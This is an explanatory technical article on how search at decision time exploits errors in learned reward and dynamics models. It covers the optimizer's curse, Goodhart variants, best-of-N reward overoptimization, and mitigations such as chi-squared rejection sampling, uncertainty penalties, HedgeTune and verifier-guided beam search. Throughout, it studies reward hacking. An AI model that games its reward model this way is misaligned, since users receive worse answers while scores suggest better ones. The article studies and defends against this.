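# Planning-time optimization against imperfect learned rewards and dynamics models

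## Why search selects the errors of a learned model

Planning-time optimization uses search, at the moment of decision, to find the action or answer that a predictive model scores highest. Examples include a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, a warehouse robot that simulates a few hundred paths before it sets off, and a language-model system that drafts many answers and returns the one with the top score. Chess programs can search with exact rules, but in most other settings a model learned from data stands in for the rules, the goal or both. Such a model is wrong in places, and a search that compares many options by predicted score tends to choose one the model overrates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, economists know a broader version of it as Goodhart's law, and reinforcement learning researchers call it planner overfitting or model exploitation.

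### Planners and learned models

A robot delivering parcels in an office building is always in some state (its position, speed and battery charge) and takes some action at each step. This is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that gives a number for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is 100 steps. A policy assigns an action to every state, and its value is the average return it earns.

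The robot has neither the real transition function nor the real reward function. Its engineers train a dynamics model, or world model, on logged trips to predict the next state from the current state and an action. They train a reward model on office workers' ratings of past deliveries to predict how good a trip is. The ratings and the reward model only estimate the true reward, which is the quality that matters. At deployment, the planner compares candidate routes by predicted score and picks one. Robots often use model predictive control (MPC), in which the planner works out several steps, the robot executes the first, and the planner starts again from the resulting state.

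Engineers can also optimize in advance. They train a policy against the two models until its predicted return is high, then install that policy, which reacts to each state without any search. The same model error has different effects in the two designs. Suppose the dynamics model treats glass doors as open doorways. A policy trained against it may well learn to drive into glass, but engineers can run the fixed policy in the building for a week, watch it hit a door, and repair the data before release. The policy also has to handle thousands of states with one set of parameters, so an error that raises the predicted return in only a few unusual states has little influence on what it learns.

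A planner composes a new, untested plan for the robot's exact state, and any error within reach of the search can decide the outcome. An operator can also give the planner ten times the computing power without changing the model, in which case earlier tests were run on a weaker search than the one now in use. Replanning helps a little. If a wheel slips, the next round of MPC starts from the robot's actual position and corrects the drift. But replanning doesn't correct persistent errors. If the model represents a glass door as an open doorway, it will still do so after every replanning.

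### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even if a model's estimates are all unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is worth less, on average, than its estimate. This happens because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its value is overestimated. For example, if three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates are unbiased with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, but whoever picks that option receives 0. With thirty options, the average shortfall is about 2, as Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) recounts.

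The gap narrows when the options' true values differ more, because estimation errors then change the choice less often. If the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a faulty simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than it suggested.

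Suppose the robot now compares 1,000 routes. The routes' true values and the model's errors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A predicted score is the sum of the two, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest predicted score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of any particular score, and the chosen route's true value averages about 2.3. The best route's true value averages about 3.2, but the robot cannot tell which route that is.

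So the robot gets half of what the model predicted, but still 2.3 more than a route picked at random would have given it. Increasing the search to 10,000 routes raises the predicted value to 5.4 and the true value to 2.7, so the disappointment grows even though the outcome improves. The optimizer's curse on its own produces disappointment, where the result falls short of the forecast, but not degradation, where more search makes the result itself worse.

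Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good options usually are, then choose by the corrected estimates. Here the correction halves every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice, because the scores keep their order. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) illustrates this with medical trials at two noise levels. If the noise has the same spread as true quality, the measured effect should be halved; if it has three times the spread, the measured effect should be divided by ten. A score of 4 from a noisy trial then becomes 0.4, and a score of 2 from a precise one becomes 1. This correction requires knowing which trials are noisy.

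### When more search makes the result worse

Selecting high-scoring options is safer when errors are Gaussian, because extreme errors are so rare. Among draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred exceed five standard deviations. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a fairly large true value combined with a fairly large error. With heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they grow, a very high score most likely comes from one extreme error, and the option's true value is probably ordinary.

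In Neyman's last example, the noise level of each trial is unknown and follows a log-normal distribution, so most trials are decent and a few are very unreliable. Expected quality rises with the measured score until the score reaches about 2.8, where expected quality is 0.57. Beyond that point it falls, because a higher score is mostly evidence of a less reliable trial.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model search as keeping only options whose score exceeds a threshold, and prove two results for a threshold that rises without limit. If the error is independent of true value and its tail falls off faster than any exponential, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit, provided true value itself has no ceiling. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than true value, the average true value of the remaining options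 falls back to the average of all options, the same as with no search.

If the error is independent of an option's true value, selection cannot do worse than average. A higher true value can only help an option pass the threshold, so selection never favors bad options. Heavy-tailed error can still waste the search by returning the result to the average. A reader objected to calling this "catastrophic" under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), the post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa from which the paper grew, and the reply was that independent error cannot do worse. The result can fall below average only if the error depends on the option's true value.

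Glass doors introduce that dependence. Suppose the Gaussian routes stay the same, except that one route in a thousand now leads through a glass door. The model scores all of these routes at 8, but their true value is −5 because the robot hits the glass. Any search that comes across one of them will choose it.

| Routes compared | Predicted value, Gaussian errors only | True value, Gaussian errors only | Predicted value, with glass doors | True value, with glass doors |
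|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 | −5.0 |

True value peaks at about 1.3, when the robot compares forty or fifty routes. With 1,000 routes, there is a 63% chance that at least one includes a glass door, and the robot would do better to choose at random. The predicted value keeps rising as the robot compares more routes, so the decline in true value does not appear in the planner's own numbers.

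Gaussian errors also do harm if they are large and have a strong negative correlation with true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes Gaussian goals and errors that are correlated. It gives the true value of heavily selected options as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score threshold, where a is the variance of true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the factor is again one half. The paper's theorem assumes that a is larger than b, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption, the factor can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point.

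An error that depends on true value can also limit the gains from search, even when the model is unbiased everywhere and exact about the best options. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is noisy for options with true values between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from options in that range with lucky errors, since an option outside it scores 10 only if its true value is 10. The paper puts the limiting true value at 0, but it should be 1, the top of the range, because the better options within the range still reach high scores more often. In either case the gains from search stop at the limit, whereas they would have continued if the model had been equally noisy about every option.

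Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models for language-model answers gave to tens of thousands of token sequences, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, more search would be safe, but other researchers had already measured true quality falling under heavy optimization of such models. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors are not independent, and that whatever drives the error up also tends to make the answer bad. They infer this from only two models and could not search the far tail thoroughly, but dependence explains the glass-door example better than bad luck does.

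These cases are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four variants. The regressional variant is the optimizer's curse, in which basketball players picked by height alone play worse than their height suggests. In the extremal variant, search leaves the range in which score and value were correlated, as it does at the glass door. In the causal variant, someone acts on a correlate of the goal that doesn't cause it, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial variant, another agent manipulates the score. Bayesian correction handles the regressional variant where it can be computed. In principle it also handles the extremal variant, but only under a prior that already allows for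 cases like the glass door, and the planner is searching for the options that score well under that prior.

### Average error and uniform error

The glass doors have little effect on the usual measure of a model's quality, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). Over all routes, it is 1.00 without them and 1.08 with them. A test on 500 random routes has a 61% chance of containing no glass door at all. Both figures are for routes that haven't been selected by a search. When the robot searches through 1,000 candidates, the share of glass-door routes among those it drives rises from 0.1% to 63%, and the average error over the routes it drives is very large.

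A guarantee that survives search has to hold for every option. Suppose the predicted value P(a) of each option a is within ε of its true value V(a). The planner picks the option with the highest prediction; call it "chosen", and call the truly best one "best". Then

V(chosen) ≥ P(chosen) − ε ≥ P(best) − ε ≥ V(best) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because the chosen option had the highest prediction. The planner loses at most 2ε, and it loses that much when the model underestimates the best option by ε and overestimates the chosen one by ε. This bound doesn't depend on how many options the planner searches. A uniform error bound is sufficient for safe search but not necessary, since search also helps in the Gaussian example, where no finite ε exists.

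Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same result for whole policies. If a planner searches a restricted set of policies, its loss is at most the value lost through the restriction plus twice the largest gap between real and predicted value for any policy in the set. A bigger set lowers the first term and can only raise the second. In experiments on small random MDPs with scarce data, planning with an intermediate discount factor, and so a shorter horizon, earned more reward in the real environment than planning with the true discount factor.

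They also give the price of a uniform bound. With n samples of every pair of state and action, twice the largest gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(2·R_max/(1−γ)²) · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / δ) / 2n ),

where R_max is the largest reward and |S|, |A| and |Π| count the states, actions and policies. Take a toy world of ten states and two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, all 1,024 deterministic policies and 95% confidence. Returns there cannot exceed 100, so a bound above 100 is empty. It takes about 272,000 samples of each of the twenty pairs to get below that. The bound is loose, and real performance is usually far better, but a guarantee is only as good as its bound.

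A robot with a camera never sees most of its possible states even once, let alone 272,000 times. Training lowers the model's average error on the available data, which cover the options that people or earlier policies chose. For other options, the model extrapolates. No finite set of tests can bound the largest error without an assumption about how fast the error can change between tested options. Testing every option is impractical for text, where Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences in their experiments above 10^2000. A bound that holds for every option is easier to find when physics limits the error, as with a vehicle of known mass in wind of known maximum strength. Control engineers can then plan against stricter limits than the real ones, so that no error within the bound causes a collision.

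## Choosing the best of many answers with a learned reward model

Text has no comparable physical limit, and the simplest planner for it is best-of-N sampling. A language model independently samples N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. With N = 1 the system returns an ordinary answer, and a larger N makes the search stronger. The method needs no extra training and works with almost any language model. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that choosing the top score can make reward hacking worse if the reward model is flawed.

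### A rare error under selection

Rare overrated answers affect best-of-N in the same way that the glass doors affected the robot's search. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets a top score from the reward model, so best-of-N picks it whenever it appears.

To see how this affects the average result, suppose the predicted scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and equal the true rewards, except for the top 0.1% of scores, which belong to the overrated answers and have a true reward of 0.

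| N | Chance of returning an overrated answer | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.00 | 0.37 |

True reward peaks when the system draws N = 31 answers. At N = 1,000, selection makes the overrated answers 632 times more likely than they are under the base distribution. This density ratio cannot exceed N, because the system can only return an answer it has drawn, and each answer has only N chances to be drawn.

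### Reward overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labeled by the gold model. Then they selected answers with the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold model.

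They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the selected answers. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N−1)/N, or 1.4 at N = 10 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the average gold score of ordinary answers set to 0, the gold score of the selected answers followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

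The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at N = 10, the gain would fall to 0 at about N = 740. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it predicted the scores well.

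Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection. More training data also helped, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were already better without it, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. For reinforcement learning against the same reward models, the term βd became β log d, and training used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

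Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. They fitted the formula to one family of models, using a learned model in place of the true reward. The formula leaves out any gap between what labelers mark as better and what people want.

The same pattern appears when the true reward is whether an answer is correct. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 512 answers to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test set and selected among them with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST). For all three language models they tried, the reward model's score for the selected answer kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

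### What a small average error guarantees

The previous section's bound of 2ε required a limit on the error for every option. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) instead define ε² as the mean squared difference between predicted and true reward over answers from the base distribution, which is the error that training reduces. In the example above, ε² is about 0.001 and ε about 0.032.

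The regret of best-of-N is the difference in average true reward between it and some better way of answering, called the comparator. How hard the comparator is to match depends on its coverage C, the average density ratio of its answers relative to the base distribution. If 1% of the base model's answers are correct and the comparator gives only those, each is 100 times likelier under the comparator than under the base model, so C = 100. A low C means that the base model already often gives the answers the comparator would give.

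If N is at least of order C·ln(R_max/ε), where R_max is the largest possible reward, then up to a constant factor the regret is at most

R_max · C · ln(R_max/ε) / N + √(N·ε²).

As N grows, the fraction shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's, while the square root grows because selection concentrates on the reward model's errors. The average error on selected answers equals the average, over the base distribution, of each answer's error times its density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average squared density ratio. Since the density ratio averages 1 and never exceeds N, its average square is at most N, which gives the bound √N · ε.

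For the example in the table, this square root is 0.1 at N = 10 and 0.32 at N = 100. At N = 1,000 it is 1, the full range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual losses from choosing overrated answers are smaller, at 0.01, 0.10 and 0.63. But unlike the 2ε bound, a bound based on average error weakens as N grows.

No better proof can remove the growth with N, because Huang and colleagues construct, for any N above a small constant, a case in which the regret of best-of-N is about √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. They also show that even with the best choice of N, its guaranteed regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3). The lower bound on regret for any method that draws answers and looks at their scores is ¼·√(C·ε²), which is proportional to ε. With an ε of 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001 before constants and coverage. So best-of-N can do considerably worse than the reward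 model's accuracy would allow.

A well-chosen N still brings best-of-N close to the floor if the comparator's largest density ratio is small, not only its average. This is the case for tasks with right and wrong answers. In the example with C = 100, every correct answer has a density ratio of 100, so the largest ratio equals the average. When quality is a matter of degree, the largest ratio can be exponentially greater than the average.

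The results above take ε as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which kinds of reward can be learned from labeled answers when each answer is either acceptable or not. A class of reward functions is learnable exactly when its "alignment dimension" is finite. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which the class contains a reward function for every possible pattern of winners. If a tenth of ordinary answers are acceptable, about 46 candidates will include an acceptable one 99% of the time, and the learner then picks it out through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. In their setup, each training prompt has as many candidates as the system will face in use, and the amount of data required may depend on that number, so a guarantee for 46 candidates doesn't automatically extend to 10,000.

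### Separating computation from caution

Raising N in best-of-N gives more chances of a good answer but also weakens the only restraint on the search. Huang and colleagues propose a method that sets caution separately, with a parameter β.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), and choose the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through N draws in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return an ordinary answer.

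With enough draws, this rejection sampling approximates the distribution that maximizes average predicted reward minus β times the χ²-divergence from the base distribution. The χ²-divergence is half the average squared distance between the density ratio and 1, so the penalty rises steeply when a few answers become much more likely than under the base distribution. This is a form of pessimism because the reward model is least reliable on answers that are rare under the base distribution.

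In the table's example, β = 0.005 gives a cutoff of 0.9 and makes the highest-scoring answers 20 times more likely. The system then returns an overrated answer about 2% of the time, whether N is 1,000 or a million. The average true reward is about 0.95, slightly above best-of-N's peak and far above its 0.37 at N = 1,000.

Up to a constant factor, the regret is at most √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β once N exceeds roughly R_max/β. This bound does not depend on N, so it still holds as the search samples more answers. Setting β to √(ε²/C) reduces the bound to the same order as the lowest regret any method can guarantee. However, an operator rarely knows ε or C, and the bound becomes useless if β is far too small. The theorem guarantees only that regret stays within the bound, so results may still get worse as N grows.

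The more familiar KL penalty weights answers in proportion to exp(score/β), which can make some answers exponentially more likely. Rejection sampling with these weights can take a number of draws exponential in R_max/β. Under the χ² penalty, the number of draws grows only linearly in R_max/β, up to a logarithmic factor.

The experiments support the theory's claims about stability more than those about peak performance. When Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, generated 8,192 answers per GSM8K question and OASST was the reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary answers, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the χ² method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the noise. The comparison also favored the χ² method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but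 left N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They attribute the small differences to the tasks all having right and wrong answers, a case in which tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal under their theory.

### The dispute over whether best-of-N is optimal

Adam Block, who co-wrote that work, reached a different conclusion a year later. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, up to a logarithm, when judged by win rate. Win rate is the probability that the selected answer beats one drawn from the base distribution, with a tie counting as half a win.

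Sriraman and Block argue that win rate fits practice better, since labelers compare answers instead of assigning them numbers, and a true numerical reward may not exist beyond those comparisons. Multiplying every predicted reward by ten also changes the squared error, even though best-of-N still picks the same answers. They instead use the pairwise error, which is the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. Cases where only one of the two rewards is tied count half.

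| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate |
| Reward-model error | Mean squared difference | Pairwise error |
| Comparator's distance from the base distribution | Average density ratio | Excess of the density ratio over a cap M |
| Tuned best-of-N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-N at large N | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

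The results for best-of-N depend mostly on whether success is measured by average reward or by win rate. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worth 1,000 points and all others are worth between 0 and 1. A system that returns an answer from the 99th percentile scores at least 999 points lower in average reward than a comparator that always finds the exceptional answer, but its win rate is only about 0.01 lower. The lower bounds against best-of-N rely on rare, high-value answers like this one, which barely affect win rate.

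Win rate also ignores how harmful an answer is. A disastrous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one lost comparison, so a high win rate reveals little about how bad the losses are. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee low regret in average reward. Win rate seems a reasonable standard for a chatbot that competes on users' preferences, but a poor one where a single answer could do serious damage. For tasks with right or wrong answers, win rate and average reward coincide, and the two papers reach the same conclusion about best-of-N.

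Tuning remains necessary under either measure. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the loss from the reward model's mistakes grows in proportion to N times the pairwise error, up to a logarithmic factor. They therefore offer a variant that draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M, which has the same form as the quantilizers discussed later. No answer becomes much more than M times likelier, however large N is, and the bound on regret contains M times the pairwise error plus a 1/N term that vanishes as N grows. In the table's example, M = 20 means choosing among the top 5% of answers, with an average true reward of about 0.955. This is slightly better than the χ² method, and the procedure is much simpler.

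Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the χ² method, even with its best β, has many times the win-rate regret of their variant. Their guarantee weakens if the opponent is a stronger model than the base model. The error term is then multiplied by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of giving an answer to the base model's, and L could be enormous for long texts from a much better model.

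### Subtracting an uncertainty score from each answer

Limits on the density ratio apply equally to all high-scoring answers, whether or not there is any sign that the reward model is wrong about them. Yu, Wu and Block consider the χ² method too conservative for this reason, and in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) they instead penalize individual answers that look unfamiliar. This penalty reverses a technique from reinforcement learning, where agents explore by seeking states whose features they predict badly.

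The method freezes the reward model and trains a second, smaller network to predict the internal features that one of the reward model's layers computes for ordinary answers from the language model. At deployment, the squared prediction error is the uncertainty score, since it should be small for familiar answers and large for unusual ones. The system subtracts λ times this uncertainty from the predicted reward and returns the answer with the highest result. This takes about as much compute as scoring each answer twice.

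If λ times the uncertainty were at least as large as the reward model's error on every answer, the true reward of the chosen answer would be at least its corrected score for any N. But training the second network does not guarantee that its errors are large wherever the reward model's are. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats best-of-N, but their proof covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards and strong conditions. Penalties of this kind are closely related to planning for the worst case.

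They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and used OASST as the reward model. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions. The other two tests were MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

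| Benchmark | Predicted reward only | Uncertainty score only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination nearly removes the decline. In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy still falls 1.5 points from its peak, although they describe it as rising steadily with N. On the two harder tests, the uncertainty score alone, which picks the most familiar-looking answer and ignores predicted quality, beats every use of the reward model, including the combination. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model is so misleading that giving it any weight lowers accuracy.

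Some of the gain from using familiarity may come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which would help less on tasks without a fixed format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the correction moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format for the final number. In the other example, the correction moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

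Accuracy depended more on the design of the second network than on the weight of the penalty. When the second network learned to predict the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, the best accuracy at N = 512 was only 74.9%. More powerful versions predicted the reward model's features better but detected unusual answers worse, apparently because they had also learned to predict the features of those answers. When Yu and colleagues combined the two scores, accuracy at N = 512 stayed above 80% with anywhere from 60% to 80% of the weight on uncertainty.

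These results cover N up to 512. The corrected score is also learned, and a larger search can find wrong answers that look familiar and are rated highly. The experiments do not show how common such answers are.

### Tuning the amount of selection

Both optimality results for best-of-N assume a well-chosen N, and the reward model's own scores cannot supply it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, find it with a sample of true rewards, for example from an expensive judge that would be too slow for everyday use. They rank the sampled answers by predicted score, so that u is the share of answers that score lower. Best-of-N returns an answer of rank u with density N·u^(N−1). If r(u) is the average true reward at that rank, the average result is the integral of r(u)·N·u^(N−1), and at its peak the derivative with respect to N is zero:

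∫ r(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically. For the example in the table, the solution is N = 31.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, for any bounded and non-negative true reward, average true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, but this is too strong. Suppose r(u) = u up to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Average true reward is then 0.49 at N = 1, 0.81 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 100,000, so it turns twice. For best-of-N, the claim holds if r(u) rises and then falls, which is the usual picture of reward hacking. Otherwise, HedgeTune may settle on a peak that isn't the highest, or on a low point.

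The same approach can tune gentler forms of selection. In soft best-of-N, the system picks one of the N answers with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Setting λ to 0 ignores the reward model, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between predicted and true reward for the top 5% of scores. Once N reached about 50, soft selection with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on noisy comparisons. For the models that conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

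True ratings are often scarce, and HedgeTune doesn't account for sampling error. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the value of each N from logs with only one rated answer per prompt. They weight each rating by the density N·u^(N−1), where u is the answer's rank, estimated from fresh samples. At N = 100, a logged answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 37, and one at the median gets a weight near zero. Estimates for large N therefore depend on a few ratings and are noisy, so picking the N with the highest estimate would again be subject to the optimizer's curse.

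Their cautious rule computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over ordinary answers, valid for all candidate values of N at once, and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses N = 1. With enough logged data, the chosen N is, with high probability, no worse than ordinary answering on average over the kinds of prompts in the log, though it can still do worse on individual prompts. An operator who changes the language model or the reward model needs new estimates.

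## Searching step by step with a learned verifier

Best-of-N applies its reward model once, to finished answers. But a long mathematical solution may go wrong in its second line, and the language model then builds the rest of the answer on the mistake. Step-by-step search scores partial solutions as the model writes them, drops the low-scoring ones and uses the saved computation on the others. But the search now selects by a learned score at every step, and each selection favors partial solutions that the score overrates.

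### Process and outcome verifiers

A verifier is a learned reward model that predicts whether reasoning is correct. An outcome verifier learns from finished solutions labeled by whether the final answer is right. Given a partial solution, it estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. A process verifier learns from labels on individual steps and predicts whether each step is correct. The two can disagree, since a step that restates the question is correct but makes no progress toward the answer. Many researchers call any model that scores partial solutions a process verifier, whatever labels it learned from.

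Step labels take a lot of human work or computation to produce. People can write them, or a language model can complete a partial solution many times while a program counts how often the final answer is right. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, needed far fewer labels because their verifier writes out a check of each step before it gives a verdict. They trained it on 1,000 written checks, which contained about 8,000 step labels. On a sample of competition problems, it guided search better than a conventional verifier trained on 712,000 labels.

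### Beam search on a short problem

Beam search is the simplest way to use such scores. At each step it generates several candidate continuations, keeps a fixed number (the beam width) with the highest scores, and extends only those.

In this invented run, the question is "A ticket costs $40. The price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. What does the ticket cost now?" The right answer is $39.60, because the fall takes 10% off $44. The search compares four candidates per step and has a beam width of two.

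| Step | Candidate | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 10% rise and a 10% fall cancel out | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 10% of $40 is $4 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 1 | After the rise, the ticket costs $44 | 0.81 | No |
| 1 | 10% of $40 is $0.40 | 0.12 | No |
| 2 | Cancel out → the ticket still costs $40 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 2 | Cancel out → the final price equals the first, $40 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 2 | $4 → the rise takes the price to $44 | 0.87 | No |
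| 2 | $4 → the price falls by $4 to $36 | 0.35 | No |

At step 1, the search keeps a correct partial solution alongside the wrong one, so it can still reach the right answer. At step 2, both continuations of the wrong one score higher than the correct continuation, although they make the same claim in different words. The search drops the correct partial solution, and because beam search never returns to one it has dropped, the only answer it can now reach is $40.

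### How selection errors accumulate

Suppose one candidate step in a thousand is wrong but gets a top score from the verifier. A search that draws 20 candidates per step and keeps the highest-scoring one then has a 2% chance of following a wrong candidate at each step. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, over 20 steps and 87% over 100. The risk per step would have to be about 0.26% to hold the risk over 20 steps to 5%.

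Drawing more candidates increases this risk. With 200 per step, the risk is 18% at each step and 98% over 20 steps. Best-of-N makes only one selection, however long the answer, but it spends compute on finishing many solutions that went wrong early.

### When plain sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes independent solutions. They tested two open models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. Each method produced between 1 and 32 finished solutions per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of these solutions was correct.

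With one finished solution each, search with a process verifier beat ordinary sampling on GSM8K by over 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with an outcome verifier at only 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Beam search fell behind even though it drew eight candidates at each step for every path it kept. Drawing more candidates for a fixed beam width didn't help, and sometimes lowered coverage.

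The next table gives guided search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. MATH grades its problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. In the last two rows, the training data for the model and verifier excluded problems of the tested level.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
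|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Unfamiliar level 4 | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Unfamiliar level 5 | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution several times and counted it as usable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the outcome verifier's failures, the search had generated usable partial solutions and then dropped all of them at some step. Hard problems have few usable candidates at each step, so a few overrated wrong candidates can displace all the usable ones. The verifier also ranks candidates less accurately on unfamiliar problems. The process verifier's larger losses may be partly due to noisy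 training data, in which some step labels were missing.

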